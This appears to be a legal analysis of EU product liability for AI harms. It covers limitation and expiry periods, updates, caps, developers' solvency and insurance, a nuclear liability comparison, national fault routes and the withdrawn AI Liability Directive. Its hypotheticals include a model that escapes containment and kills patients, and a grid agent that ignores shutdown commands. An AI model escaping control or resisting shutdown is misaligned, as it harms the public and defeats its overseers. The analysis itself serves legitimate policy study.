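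The CJEU's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026) summarises a ruling on these time limits. The three-year period starts when the victim knows, or should know, of the defect, the producer, and damage that has "definitively become apparent" and is linked to the defective product. Later deterioration does not change the start date. The Court also upheld the 10-year limit, because someone with a progressive illness can sue once the damage is apparent, and suing stops the 10 years from running. Member states may let a victim who has already received compensation claim more if the illness gets worse.

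The ruling concerns the 1985 Directive, but it should also apply to Article 16, which is worded almost identically. If a chatbot user is diagnosed with depression in March 2029 and learns that June that a defect in the chatbot caused it, she has until June 2032 to sue, even if she is still getting worse. For someone with the same diagnosis but no reason to connect it with the chatbot, the three-year period does not start until they have reason to make that connection.

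The Court confirmed that victims can also sue for fault, for instance because a company kept selling a product it knew to be defective. Victims may have longer to bring that claim. French law allows 10 years from the day a bodily injury stabilises (Rousselot 2026, *Responsabilité du fait des produits défectueux*).

### Ten years, or 25 for a latent injury

The expiry period in Article 17 runs regardless of what the victim knows. If the model in the attack case went on sale in March 2027 and investigators identified it only in 2038, the right to compensation would have ended in March 2037, before the three-year limitation period began.

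In recital 57, the European Parliament and Council justify the time limit on the grounds that products age and safety standards rise. This is a good reason to limit claims over products such as lawnmowers, but it is weaker for an AI model that its developer can still update. Still, without any limit, a company would have to keep money or insurance available for every product it had ever sold.

The period is 25 years if the victim could not sue within 10 "due to the latency of a personal injury". Suppose an AI agent that runs a chemical plant goes on sale in March 2027 and releases a carcinogen in 2033, and a neighbour develops cancer in 2046. The 25 years run from the sale, so the neighbour's right to compensation lasts until March 2052, and a neighbour who falls ill in 2053 is too late. If the leak happens in 2038, the longer period probably helps nobody, because what prevented the neighbours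 from suing within 10 years was the date of the leak rather than the latency of their illness.

The same is true of a dormant software fault. The agent in the outage case, also sold from March 2027, might contain a fault that appears only under a rare combination of grid conditions. If that combination first occurs in April 2037 and the 200 victims die within days, their injuries are not latent and their families have no claim under the Directive. If the outage came in February 2037 instead, the families would have only a few weeks to file a claim.

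The families might argue that a right is meaningless if it expires before anyone is hurt. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights accepted a similar argument in *Howald Moor*, about a Swiss 10-year limit that had ended an asbestos victim's claim before he could know he was ill. In LF's case, the Court of Justice declined to apply that ruling because the damage from a progressive illness is likely to become apparent within 10 years. Rousselot concludes that the court deliberately set latent harm aside. The court's reasoning does not cover a dormant fault, so the families would have an arguable case. They would probably still lose, because the lawmakers considered late damage and extended the period only for latent injuries.

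Few hosted chatbots are likely to stay on sale for 10 years, so this gap matters mainly for models built into long-lived equipment, such as substations or hospital machines, and for downloaded weights that people keep using.

A claimant who sues the wrong company can also run out of time. *New circumstances bypass 10 year substitution period for incorrect proceedings* (EUbusiness, 2009) reports a ruling that a claimant who mistakenly sued a supplier cannot switch to the producer after 10 years, except where the producer wholly owns the supplier. Article 17 of the revised directive is more generous because a victim keeps the right to compensation by suing "an economic operator" that can be liable. A timely claim against an authorised representative might therefore also preserve the claim against the developer, but suing both within the 10 years would be safer.

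### When an update restarts the expiry period

Minor updates do not affect the expiry period (recital 58), but a substantial modification starts a new one. If the modification comes from a software update or continuous learning, the new period begins when the change happens (recital 40).

The AI Act defines substantial modification for AI systems, but Freshfields notes that it does not explicitly apply the concept to the fine-tuning of general-purpose models. Courts would then probably use the Directive's own test, which requires both an unforeseen change and a new, different or greater hazard. A patch that only makes a model safer does not meet the second condition. An update that lets a text-only model operate machinery would probably meet both, unless the developer had foreseen it in its first risk assessment. A developer that plans its upgrades far ahead might therefore make large changes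 for years without restarting the original 10-year period.

The time limit is less clear for a dangerous mistake in a late update. Suppose a model has been sold since March 2027, and its developer issues an update with a lethal flaw in January 2037. If the update is minor, victims have only until that March to sue. They could argue that a lethal flaw is an unforeseen change in performance that increases the risk, which would make the update a substantial modification whatever its size. They could also argue that the update is software, and so a product with its own 10 years. Recital 58 is compatible with this second argument, since it protects only the period "that applies to the original product". No court has ruled on either argument. If both fail, victims would have the least time to sue over the newest flaws.

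Izquierdo Grau (2026) argues in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning* that a 10-year period from first marketing is unsuitable for products that keep learning, because their features may change over time. He has generative AI in mind, but a generative model whose weights stay fixed between releases does not raise this problem.

A model that keeps learning may change in thousands of small steps, none of them substantial. The developer would argue that the period never restarts. Victims would compare the current model with the one first sold, and Article 4(18) supports them by referring to the product's "original performance". The court would still need a date on which the accumulated changes became substantial, and probably only the developer's records could show it.

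### A model released in March 2027

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 March 2027 and issues minor updates in 2028 and 2029. On 1 June 2030 it makes a substantial modification. Some customers install the modified version, while others keep running older copies on their own computers. On 10 May 2038 the model injures someone.

| What caused the harm | Expiry period ends | Does a claim survive? |
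|---|---|---|
| The original 2027 version | March 2037 | No |
| The original with the minor updates | March 2037 | No |
| The version modified in 2030 | June 2040 | Yes |
| The original version, through an exposure in 2035 that causes no symptoms until May 2038 | March 2052 | Yes |

A person injured by the modified version who learns everything on the day of the injury would ordinarily have until May 2041 to sue, but the expiry period shortens this to June 2040, leaving a little over two years. The person with the latent illness has the full three years, until May 2041, and longer if the defect is discovered later.

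The modified version may still contain a flaw that dates from 2027. The developer could argue that the new period covers only what it changed in 2030, but Article 17 does not divide a product into old and new parts, so the victim should also have a claim for the old flaw. The victim is worse off if another company made the modification, because that company has a defence for parts it did not affect, and the original developer could argue that its 10 years ended in 2037.

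### Models released before 9 December 2026

The 1985 Directive will continue to govern products marketed or put into service by 8 December 2026, even if they cause damage years later (Article 21). People harmed by an AI model released by then will have to argue that software was a product under the old law. They also cannot use the new rules on evidence or the 25-year period, so they will have only 10 years to claim, even for a latent injury.

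The date of first marketing is easy to establish for a kettle. Under the Commission's guide to EU product rules, each individual item is placed on the market separately, so a kettle first sold in 2027 falls under the new rules even if its design dates from 2020. A hosted model has no individual items, because every customer uses the same software on the developer's servers.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Assume European customers could use it from the start, and one subscribed that month while another subscribes in January 2027. If the product is the model, OpenAI placed it on the market in November, and the 1985 Directive governs both customers' claims. If each customer's access is a separate product, the new Directive governs the second customer's claim. The same question arises for any Claude or Gemini model that was on sale in Europe before the cut-off.

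Victims would prefer the second reading, and they could cite the Commission's guide in support. But it would make the rights of 10,000 families in the attack case depend on when the attacker had opened an account. The expiry period would also start again with each new subscriber, so a developer could never tell when its liability for a model would end. The first reading is more sensible. It also fits a 2006 ruling, *O'Byrne*, in which the Court of Justice held that a product enters circulation when it leaves production and enters a marketing process in the form offered to the public.

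Victims of an escaped model, by contrast, would benefit if a court treated all copies of the model as one product. The argument for separate products is stronger for downloaded weights than for hosted models, because each customer receives a copy.

Under the European Law Institute's approach, a model that a company uses only within its own service might never count as placed on the market. The relevant date would then be when the company first used it commercially in the Union.

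The 1985 Directive will matter less as developers replace their models, because a newly trained model first sold in 2027 is a new product even if it keeps the old name. A new product can contain an old model. If the firm in the outage case builds its agent on GPT-6.2 Astra and first sells the agent in 2027, victims can sue that firm under the new Directive for a defect in the model. If they sued OpenAI, it could argue that only the 1985 Directive applies because the model was already on the market in 2026.

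## Whether a liable company could pay

A victim who sues in time and wins still has to collect the money. The Directive does not cap what a liable company owes, but it also does not ensure that the company can pay. In the attack case, one of the richest AI developers could probably compensate every victim in full, but a small developer would go bankrupt after paying a tiny fraction of the claims.

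### No ceiling on liability

Under Article 15, neither a contract nor a national law may limit a company's liability to an injured person. If a chatbot costs 20 euros a month and its terms of use limit the developer's liability to one year's fees, that 240-euro limit has no effect on a claim by a user the chatbot injures. Companies can still limit what they owe each other, because the rule applies only "in relation to the injured person".

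The 1985 Directive let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from the same defect at 70 million euros or more. Wagner notes that Germany adopted a cap and France did not. A cap of 70 million euros would limit the 60,000 victims in the attack case to an average of less than 1,200 euros.

Caps had support partly because some legal systems, including Germany's, tend to limit liability that does not require fault. Wagner answers that French law combines strict liability with unlimited compensation. He is surprised that industry and insurers, which fought hard for the cap in the 1980s, gave it up without resistance. He suggests that the flood of claims they had feared may never have come, and that European manufacturers had less reason to defend the cap now that so many consumer goods come from China and other countries outside the EU.

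The old caps still apply to products marketed by 8 December 2026, which remain under the 1985 Directive. The German statute for those products caps liability at 85 million euros. If the model in the attack case had gone on sale in November 2026, and the cap applied to Germany's 24,000 victims together, they would receive about 3,500 euros each on average. To get more, they would have to sue under Germany's ordinary fault-based law, which has no cap. Under that law, victims must prove a defect and the harm it caused, and the manufacturer must then prove that it was not at fault.

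Bankruptcy law also limits what victims receive. Article 15 should not be read to forbid this, though a claimant might argue that it does. Article 8(5) expressly deals with victims who go uncompensated because the liable company is insolvent, so the lawmakers evidently expected ordinary bankruptcy law to apply.

Shareholders normally do not have to pay a company's debts, so a large corporate group could place a risky model in a subsidiary with few assets to limit its losses. This would not protect the parent company if it helped develop the model or put its own name on it, because either would make the parent a manufacturer too.

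### What the attack case might cost

The amount of compensation depends on national law and varies widely. Germany's Federal Court of Justice treats 10,000 euros as a guide for the grief of each close relative. The Milan court's tables, which many Italian courts follow, allow up to about 390,000 euros for the loss of a spouse, parent or child. If each of the 10,000 people killed left three such relatives, compensation for grief alone would total 300 million euros at the German figure and up to 11.7 billion euros at the Italian one.

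Compensation for injuries also varies widely. German courts may award a few hundred euros for the pain of a minor injury, but one in Limburg awarded 1 million euros in 2021 to a child with severe brain damage. Compensation for medical costs and lost income is added to these amounts.

The table shows three possible totals for the attack case. The averages are assumptions, and they include medical costs, lost income and the support that families lose.

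| Estimate | Per death (euros) | Per injury (euros) | Total (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 150,000 | 60,000 | 4.5 |
| Middle | 300,000 | 100,000 | 8 |
| High | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 25 |

In the low, middle and high estimates, injuries account for more of the total than deaths do, because five times as many people are injured as killed. If the attack left many survivors needing lifelong care, even 25 billion euros could be too low.

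### What large and small developers have

Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026, before it first sold shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company held 122 billion dollars in cash and short-term investments. The share sale in November raised another 81.3 billion dollars, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). The total is several times the high estimate.

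The company's income is much smaller than its reserves. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its operations generated 3.9 billion dollars in cash in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the middle estimate of 8 billion euros would use up more than a year's operating cash. But the business was growing fast. Its revenue in the third quarter alone was 16.8 billion dollars, more than in the first half of the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

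Investors value the company far more highly. It went public at a valuation of 1.5 trillion dollars (Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*), and the figure briefly passed 2 trillion on the first day of trading (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Victims could not count on that value, because a share price reflects expected profits and might collapse if the company's model had just helped cause 10,000 deaths. The company would then find it harder to raise money for compensation by selling new shares.

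Victims would also have to compete with other creditors. Tully counts $630 billion in Anthropic contracts for computing power, of which the company cannot cancel $441 billion, or 70%. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $800 billion.

Suppose a similar developer has 200 billion euros in cash but owes 440 billion under contracts it cannot cancel and 8 billion to victims. The attack drives away its customers, and the company goes bankrupt. If all these creditors rank equally and the company has nothing else of value, each receives about 45% of what it is owed, so the victims get about 3.6 billion euros. They would recover more if the data centres' owners reduced their claims by renting the computing power to someone else. They would recover less if some creditors held security over the company's assets, or if the company had already spent much of the cash.

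A developer with 40 employees and 10 million euros in assets could compensate 33 families at 300,000 euros per death. If it divided the money equally among all 60,000 victims, each would get about 167 euros.

A small company's lack of money matters less if it built its product on a large developer's defective model, because victims can collect the full amount from that developer. Victims are worst off when a small company trained its own model or heavily modified a model whose original developer is outside the Directive.

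### The insurance that companies can get

The Directive does not require manufacturers to have liability insurance. Article 20 requires the Commission to report on the availability of product liability insurance by December 2030 and every five years after that.

Known insurance policies are small compared with the harm in the attack case. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to 300 million dollars of cover for AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the amount much lower. Even 300 million dollars would come to 5,000 dollars for each of the 60,000 victims.

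*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance market's capacity. Its insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which was far less than any of the three estimates. The company had also promised to cover other parties' losses without limit, through uncapped indemnities. After a disaster, these claims could compete with those of the victims.

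Many business policies do not mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a warning that this silence could lead to disputes over claims. Insurers have increasingly removed the doubt by excluding AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available. By July, insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude AI risk more widely (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional liability policies, and that policyholders often had not checked their policies.

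Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries that companies will hesitate to use AI if they cannot insure it. An exclusion can also hurt victims by removing the only money a small company could have used to pay them. These reports mostly concern the American market. European policies may be more generous, but most leading developers are American.

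Insurers have good reason to be cautious about covering many companies that use the same AI model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of causing 10 million euros of harm. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about 100 million euros in a typical year and set its premiums to match. If all 1,000 companies use the same model, one flaw may affect them all at once. In that case the average cost is still 100 million euros a year, but the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of a 10 billion euro bill and pays nothing in other years. An insurer without enough capital to cover that bill would fail and be unable to pay the victims in full.

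Insurers are more willing to cover small and frequent losses. Tran reports that major insurers have been testing policies for financial losses from chatbots' false answers. The Directive does not cover most such losses, so these policies do little for the people it protects.

### When the company is bankrupt

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse injured many people with breast implants filled with unauthorised industrial silicone, and went into liquidation in 2010. A German patient sued the company's insurer, but the policy covered only harm in France. In 2020 the EU Court of Justice held that the EU's general ban on discrimination by nationality did not apply to this limit. A manufacturer's insurance can therefore exclude people harmed in other member states.

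Under Article 8(5), a member state may use an existing compensation scheme or set up a new one for victims whom no company can compensate, including when the liable companies are insolvent or have ceased to exist, or when no company can be held liable under the Directive. On that wording, a scheme could also help families who lost their case because nobody could have discovered the defect.

But states do not have to create such a scheme, and the Directive sets no minimum payment. Article 8(5) says schemes should "preferably" not use public revenue, while recital 41 leaves the choice between public and private money to the states. A government that waited until after the attack would probably have to use public money, because a bankrupt developer could not contribute and its competitors would object to paying for its mistake.

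The order in which victims claim can matter too. A company might pay the first 20,000 claims in full and then go bankrupt, leaving little for the rest. People whose illnesses emerge slowly are most at risk of going unpaid. The Directive gives them up to 25 years to claim, but few AI companies are certain to last that long.

### How limited assets weaken the incentive to be careful

A company that cannot pay for all the harm it causes also has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*. In its simplest form:

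expected payment = *p* × min(*H*, *A*)

Here *p* is the probability of the harm, *H* is its size, and *A* is the value of the company's assets. The term min(*H*, *A*) is the smaller of *H* and *A*, since a company cannot pay more than it owns. The formula assumes that victims can claim for the whole harm and always win.

Take a company worth 50 billion euros and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster each year.

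| Harm (billion euros) | The company pays (billion euros) | Left unpaid (billion euros) | Expected harm per year (million euros) | Expected payment per year (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 500 | 50 | 450 | 500 | 50 |

The company would pay the same amount in both rows. Suppose it could eliminate the risk by spending 100 million euros a year on safety. If the harm would be 500 billion euros, this spending would prevent 500 million euros a year in expected harm, so it is worthwhile for society. But the company would save only 50 million euros a year in expected payments, so it would lose money by being careful.

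The amount a company can expect to pay is lower still because victims might not win. If the company expected to escape liability half the time, its expected payment would fall from 50 million euros a year to 25 million.

The size of the company does not always matter. In the outage case, the Directive covers only about 0.56 billion euros of the losses, counting the damaged household property and the 200 deaths but not the injuries. A company worth 50 billion euros could easily pay that. Its incentive to prevent the harm is weak because most of the harm is outside the Directive, and more money or insurance would not change this.

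### Why unlimited liability still deters

Wagner argues that manufacturers should bear the full cost of accidents because they weigh the costs and benefits of safety when they design a product. Liability works as intended when the harm is smaller than the company's assets, because the expected payment then equals the expected harm. That condition holds for nearly all the accidents that courts deal with, and for the attack case if the developer has enough assets.

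Removing the cap considerably raised a developer's expected liability. If the attack has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, a developer under the old 70-million-euro cap would expect to pay 70,000 euros a year, which might be less than one engineer's salary. Without the cap, the developer would expect to pay 8 million euros a year under the middle estimate.

The company's owners may also have more to lose than victims could collect. If their shares are worth 1.5 trillion dollars, bankruptcy could cost them the full amount, even if the company held only a fraction of it in cash. For deterrence, *A* should therefore include the company's expected future profits. On this view, a very valuable developer has a strong reason to avoid a disaster costing 500 billion euros.

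This argument is good, but it partly depends on the company being able to survive the disaster if it were not liable. If customers and regulators would abandon the company anyway, its owners would lose their shares with or without liability, so liability would add little deterrence. The argument also does not work for a company that is already failing. A developer with 1 billion euros left and a stronger competitor might reasonably think it had little to lose by releasing a dangerous model early.

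Some precautions reduce both small and large harms. If a developer fears lawsuits over minor accidents and so makes its agent stop reliably on command, it also makes a four-day blackout less likely. Unlimited liability can therefore prevent some disasters that the company could not pay for. It is less likely to encourage precautions that matter only in an extreme case, such as protection against one very unlikely kind of attack.

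### The comparison with nuclear accidents

The international conventions on nuclear accidents deal with the same problem differently. Under the Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, victims claim against one company, the operator of the nuclear plant. They do not have to prove a defect or work out which supplier was responsible. The operator must have insurance or other financial security, and the Brussels Supplementary Convention adds public money in layers:

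1. The operator covers at least the first 700 million euros.
2. The state where the plant is located covers losses above that, up to a total of 1.2 billion euros.
3. All the participating states together contribute up to another 300 million, which brings the total to 1.5 billion euros.

In the attack case, 1.5 billion euros would come to 25,000 euros per victim. That is less than a fifth of the middle estimate, but far more than the 167 euros per victim the small developer could pay.

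The American system provides more money for nuclear accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large nuclear plant carries 500 million dollars of insurance, and after a serious accident the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute, up to a total of about 16 billion dollars. The Act limits liability to this amount. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) points out that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the harm itself.

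A legal system can require insurance without capping liability. Germany made its nuclear operators liable without limit and required up to 2.5 billion euros of cover. Japan also had unlimited liability, with compulsory cover of 120 billion yen per site, at the time of the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times the cover. The plant's owner, TEPCO, stayed in business only because the Japanese state financed it through a special fund.

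The nuclear rules suggest that compulsory cover guarantees victims a first payment even if the company is small or fails. They do not show that insurance would be enough for a catastrophe. In Japan, the state's willingness to intervene mattered much more than either the insurance or the lack of a cap on liability.

Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear power the closest parallel to advanced AI among the industries they examine, because an accident in either could cause more harm than the industry could compensate. To the objection that nuclear weapons involve central control and clear physical limits that AI lacks, they reply that they are comparing AI with power plants. They also note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. The Directive can produce a similar result in the attack case if the families prove that the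 model's weak safeguards were a defect.

However, the objection about control also applies to power plants. A reactor stays in one place, needs a licence before it starts, and has an obvious operator, so a government can check its insurance and refuse permission to run it. An AI model, by contrast, may run in thousands of places at once, and anyone can copy an open-weight model. After an attack, investigators might need months to discover which model the attacker used, whereas they would know immediately which reactor had melted down.

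Making one company liable for everything would also be harder to justify for AI. In the outage case, the firm that built the agent might have removed a safety step that the model's developer had recommended. Making only the developer liable would give the firm less reason to be careful, while making only the firm liable might leave victims without access to the developer's much larger assets. The Directive lets victims collect the full amount from any liable company, which is better for them in this respect as long as at least one of those companies can pay.

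Tran notes that private insurance for nuclear accidents often needs a government to cover losses above its limits. Governments could justify this for electricity or vaccines because the public benefits widely, but Tran questions whether taxpayers should carry the risks of private AI companies. A public guarantee could also make developers less careful if they paid nothing for it. But without one, the families in the attack case would bear whatever losses a bankrupt developer could not pay.

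## Other routes to compensation and proposals to close the gaps

A victim who gets nothing under the Directive may still have a claim under other laws. Article 2(4) preserves contractual rights, and rights under national liability rules based on grounds other than a product's defectiveness. It also leaves data protection law intact. If an AI agent leaks a patient's medical records, for example, the patient can seek compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation, including for distress.

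### Contract and fault

A contract claim can cover lost profits, but only against the other party to the contract. In the outage case, the grid operator could sue the firm that sold it the agent, subject to any liability cap in their contract. A bakery that had to close could at most sue its electricity supplier, whose terms probably limit its liability for power cuts.

A fault-based claim does not require a contract or a marketed model, and companies and cities can bring one. It is therefore the main route for the families in the escaped-model case if the model ran only in Oregon, and for the victims of an attacker who stole an unreleased model.

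In return, victims usually have to prove carelessness. The Oregon families would need to show that a careful company would have isolated its test better. The company could answer that it took the same precautions as other laboratories, an argument that would not help it under the Directive.

### Lost business in Germany, France and Italy

If the firm that built the agent in the outage case was careless, a bakery can recover four days' lost takings from it in some countries but not in others.

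Section 823(1) of the German Civil Code protects a list of interests that includes life, health and property, but not money as such. In 1958 the Federal Court of Justice therefore refused to compensate a factory that lost production after an excavator cut its power cable. In 1964 it allowed a poultry farmer's claim because a power cut had ruined eggs in an incubator, and the eggs were the farmer's property. A German bakery could therefore recover the value of dough that spoiled in a power cut, but not the profit it lost because customers stayed away.

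There is an exception if the defendant broke a law that protects the claimant against that kind of loss. Since 2023, German courts have awarded buyers of some diesel cars 5% to 15% of the purchase price because the manufacturer negligently broke EU vehicle approval rules, although the buyers' loss was purely financial. Businesses would find it difficult to argue that the AI Act protects them in the same way, because its main aims are to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and lost profits fit none of these well.

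French law has no such list. Under Article 1240 of its Civil Code, anyone whose fault causes damage must compensate for it, and French courts have awarded compensation to a factory that shut down after a contractor cut its gas supply. The loss must be certain and direct, so the bakery has a good claim, but the mill that sold it less flour has a weaker one.

Italy is in between. Its Civil Code requires damage to be "unjust" for compensation, and the courts have gradually extended this to some financial losses. In 1971 the Court of Cassation accepted in principle that a football club could claim for its own loss when a careless driver killed one of its players.

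If a quarter of the 14 billion euros of lost business occurred in France and a quarter in Germany, French businesses could sue for up to 3.5 billion euros and German businesses for very little.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

National laws also impose strict liability that does not depend on a defect. In Germany, separate statutes impose it for things like cars, railways and genetic engineering, and the courts do not extend them to new dangers. No such statute covers AI in general.

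In France, a person is strictly liable for damage caused by a thing in their keeping. The grid operator might count as the keeper of its agent, although it is doubtful that software is a "thing" for this purpose. The rule is less useful against developers, because in 2018 the Cour de cassation refused to apply it to a producer where the real complaint was that the product was unsafe.

Article 2050 of the Italian Civil Code may be the most promising route for victims. It requires anyone who causes damage through a dangerous activity to pay compensation unless they prove that they took every suitable measure to prevent it. Italian courts have applied this rule to gas cylinders and tobacco. Families in the attack case could argue that supplying a model able to help build weapons is also a dangerous activity. If a court agreed, they would not have to prove a defect. The developer would respond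 that EU law prevents Italy from applying the rule this way.

### What Article 3 stops states from doing

That answer relies on Article 3, which prevents states from making the Directive's own rules stricter or milder (full harmonisation). For example, a state cannot exempt claimants under the Directive from proving a defect, or extend the 10-year expiry period to 20 years.

The leading case on the 1985 Directive is *González Sánchez* (2002). A Spanish patient who caught hepatitis C from a blood transfusion relied on an older consumer law that was more generous than the Directive. The Court of Justice held that a state may not keep a general product liability system that rests on the same basis as the Directive but goes further. Claims on a different basis, such as fault or a seller's warranty, remain available.

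States can still adopt rules for defendants the directive does not cover. Recital 9 gives operators' strict liability for genetically engineered organisms as an example of a national rule that states can keep. In *Dutrueux*, the Court also let France keep its strict liability for public hospitals that use defective equipment, as long as claims against the producer remained possible. A law that made grid operators strictly liable for their AI agents should be lawful for the same reason.

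It is less clear whether a state could make developers strictly liable for all harm from their most capable models. The government would argue that the law based liability on the danger of the activity, not on a defect. Developers would reply that it made the same companies pay for the same injuries on terms easier for claimants, which *González Sánchez* forbids. For a model on the market, the developers' argument seems better. But if a company has used a model only outside the Union, the Directive does not apply to it, so Article 3 should not prevent a state from covering harm the model causes in that state. A state could close that gap on its own, though it might struggle to enforce a judgment abroad.

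Article 2(4) also preserves special liability systems, such as Germany's for medicines, but only if they existed on 30 July 1985, so no state can use this exception for AI.

### Public money and fines

Some victims could claim from a government. Since July 2005, EU law has required every member state to have a scheme that pays fair and appropriate compensation to victims of violent intentional crime, which would include victims in the attack case. The sums can be small. Italy had set a payment of 4,800 euros for rape, and in 2020 the Court of Justice considered this manifestly insufficient at first sight, though it added that states need not cover the whole loss. France is more generous to victims of terrorism. A special fund, financed mostly by a levy on property insurance, compensates their injuries in full.

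A government that transposes the Directive late may also owe compensation. Suppose a model first sold in January 2027 injures someone in a country that still has its old statute, and the court rejects the claim because that statute does not treat software as a product. Under *Francovich*, a 1991 ruling of the Court of Justice, the victim can sue the state for the loss its delay caused.

Fines under the AI Act are less useful to victims. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of 60 billion euros, the maximum would be 1.8 billion euros. The money goes to the public budget, not to victims. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) recounts an interview in which Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who was one of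 the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, made this point.

A fine can still help indirectly, because the regulator's findings may give claimants evidence that the model broke safety law. It could also hurt them if the developer goes bankrupt and the regulator competes with them for what is left. (German insolvency law avoids this by putting fines behind ordinary debts.)

### What the AI Liability Directive would have changed

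The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022, together with its revision of the product liability rules. The directive would have made existing fault-based claims easier to prove, without creating a new kind of liability. It would have applied to claims by both people and companies, for any type of loss covered by national law.

The proposed AI Liability Directive had two main tools. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about *high-risk AI systems*, an AI Act category that covers uses such as recruitment and medical devices. They could also have presumed part of the causal link. Suppose a hospital fails to install an update required by the instructions for its diagnostic system, and the system then misses a tumour. The patient would have had to prove that the hospital neglected the update and that the missed tumour harmed them. The court would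 then have presumed that the neglect led the system to miss the tumour, unless the hospital disproved it.

For other AI systems, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

The proposal would have affected the four cases quite differently:

- In the attack case, it would have added little. A general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so the disclosure rule would not have applied. The revised Product Liability Directive already offers disclosure and presumptions without proof of carelessness.
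- In the outage case, it would have helped more, because the AI Act treats safety components of the electricity supply as high-risk. French businesses could have used the new evidence to claim lost profits from the grid operator or the agent's maker. German businesses could have obtained the same evidence but would still have had no right to most of the money.
- In the slow-harm case, it might have helped a job applicant whom a model had discriminated against, but nobody could have claimed for the public's loss of trust.
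- In the escaped-model case, it would not have mattered that nobody had marketed the model. The families could have asked the court to presume that poor containment led to the model's behaviour, but they would first have had to prove that the containment was poor.

Bertolini was harsher, and in his study ranked keeping the proposal unchanged below having no directive at all. He argued that courts would have gone back to familiar national rules, and that the new law would have made a better one harder to adopt. His prediction about the courts seems right for most claims. His prediction about future legislation is more speculative, since the Commission had planned to review after five years whether strict liability was needed.

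### Why the Commission withdrew it

Work on the proposal stopped while lawmakers finished the AI Act, according to the European Parliament's official history of the file, *AI liability directive*. In September 2024, a study by the Parliament's research service recommended covering general-purpose models and software more widely, and considering a mixture of fault-based and strict liability. These changes would have made the proposal more useful in the attack case but harder to agree on.

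On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it foresaw no agreement. Axel Voss, the German conservative leading Parliament's work on the proposal, told Euronews (2025) that the decision meant "a Wild West approach to AI liability". But Parliament was divided, and in May its consumer protection committee recommended rejecting the proposal. The Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, and in December the legal affairs committee voted against challenging the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

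Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave the same explanation to Parliament in October 2026. According to Soares, he said the Commission had supported the proposal but national governments were very reluctant. But according to the official history, Poland, which chaired the governments' meetings in early 2025, had wanted to continue.

### Two plans for strict liability

The European Parliament had asked for something much stronger in 2020. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, adopted by 626 votes to 25, contains a complete draft regulation that would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable. Bertolini's study revives the idea on different terms, which Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, compares with the Directive's.

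| | The Directive | Parliament's 2020 text | Bertolini's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mainly the manufacturer | The operator of a listed high-risk system | The provider or deployer of a high-risk system, or both |
| Does the victim have to prove a defect? | Yes | No | No |
| Losses covered | Injury, some property and private data | Injury, property (including companies') and serious immaterial harm with a proven economic loss | Any physical or virtual harm, including to the AI system |
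| Maximum | None | 2 million euros for death and injury, 1 million for other harm | None |
| Could an undiscoverable flaw be a defence? | Yes, in most states | No | No |

Under both plans the company would escape liability for *force majeure*, an extraordinary event outside its control.

The caps in the 2020 text would have made it almost useless in a disaster. If the same operation of a system harmed several people, their combined compensation could not exceed the maximum. In the outage case, the families of the 200 dead would share 2 million euros, or 10,000 euros each, and less if injured people also claimed. The operator would owe at most 1 million euros for 3.5 billion euros of damage to household and business property, so a household that had lost 100 euros would receive about 3 cents.

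Victims could argue that each shutdown command was a separate operation with its own cap. One recital also describes the cap as applying to harm to "a single person", which is hard to reconcile with the rule that victims share it. The drafters foresaw that a mass accident would exceed the caps, and encouraged states to set up temporary compensation funds.

The text was more useful where the Directive does not apply, because it covered harm in the Union wherever the system was running. It would therefore have closed the Oregon gap. If the escaped model had been on the high-risk list, the families of the eleven dead patients would have shared 2 million euros, about 182,000 euros per family. If it had not been listed, the company would have had to prove that it was not at fault, but national law would have set the compensation without the European cap, so some victims would have been better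 off.

The 2020 text also gave injured people 30 years from the date of the harm to bring a claim. That would help victims of a dormant fault, whose rights under the Directive can expire before the accident. The text required operators to carry insurance, but only enough to cover the capped amounts.

The proposal would have done little in the attack case. The attacker had day-to-day control of the model. The developer would have been a "backend operator", and the proposal excluded backend operators whom product liability law already covered.

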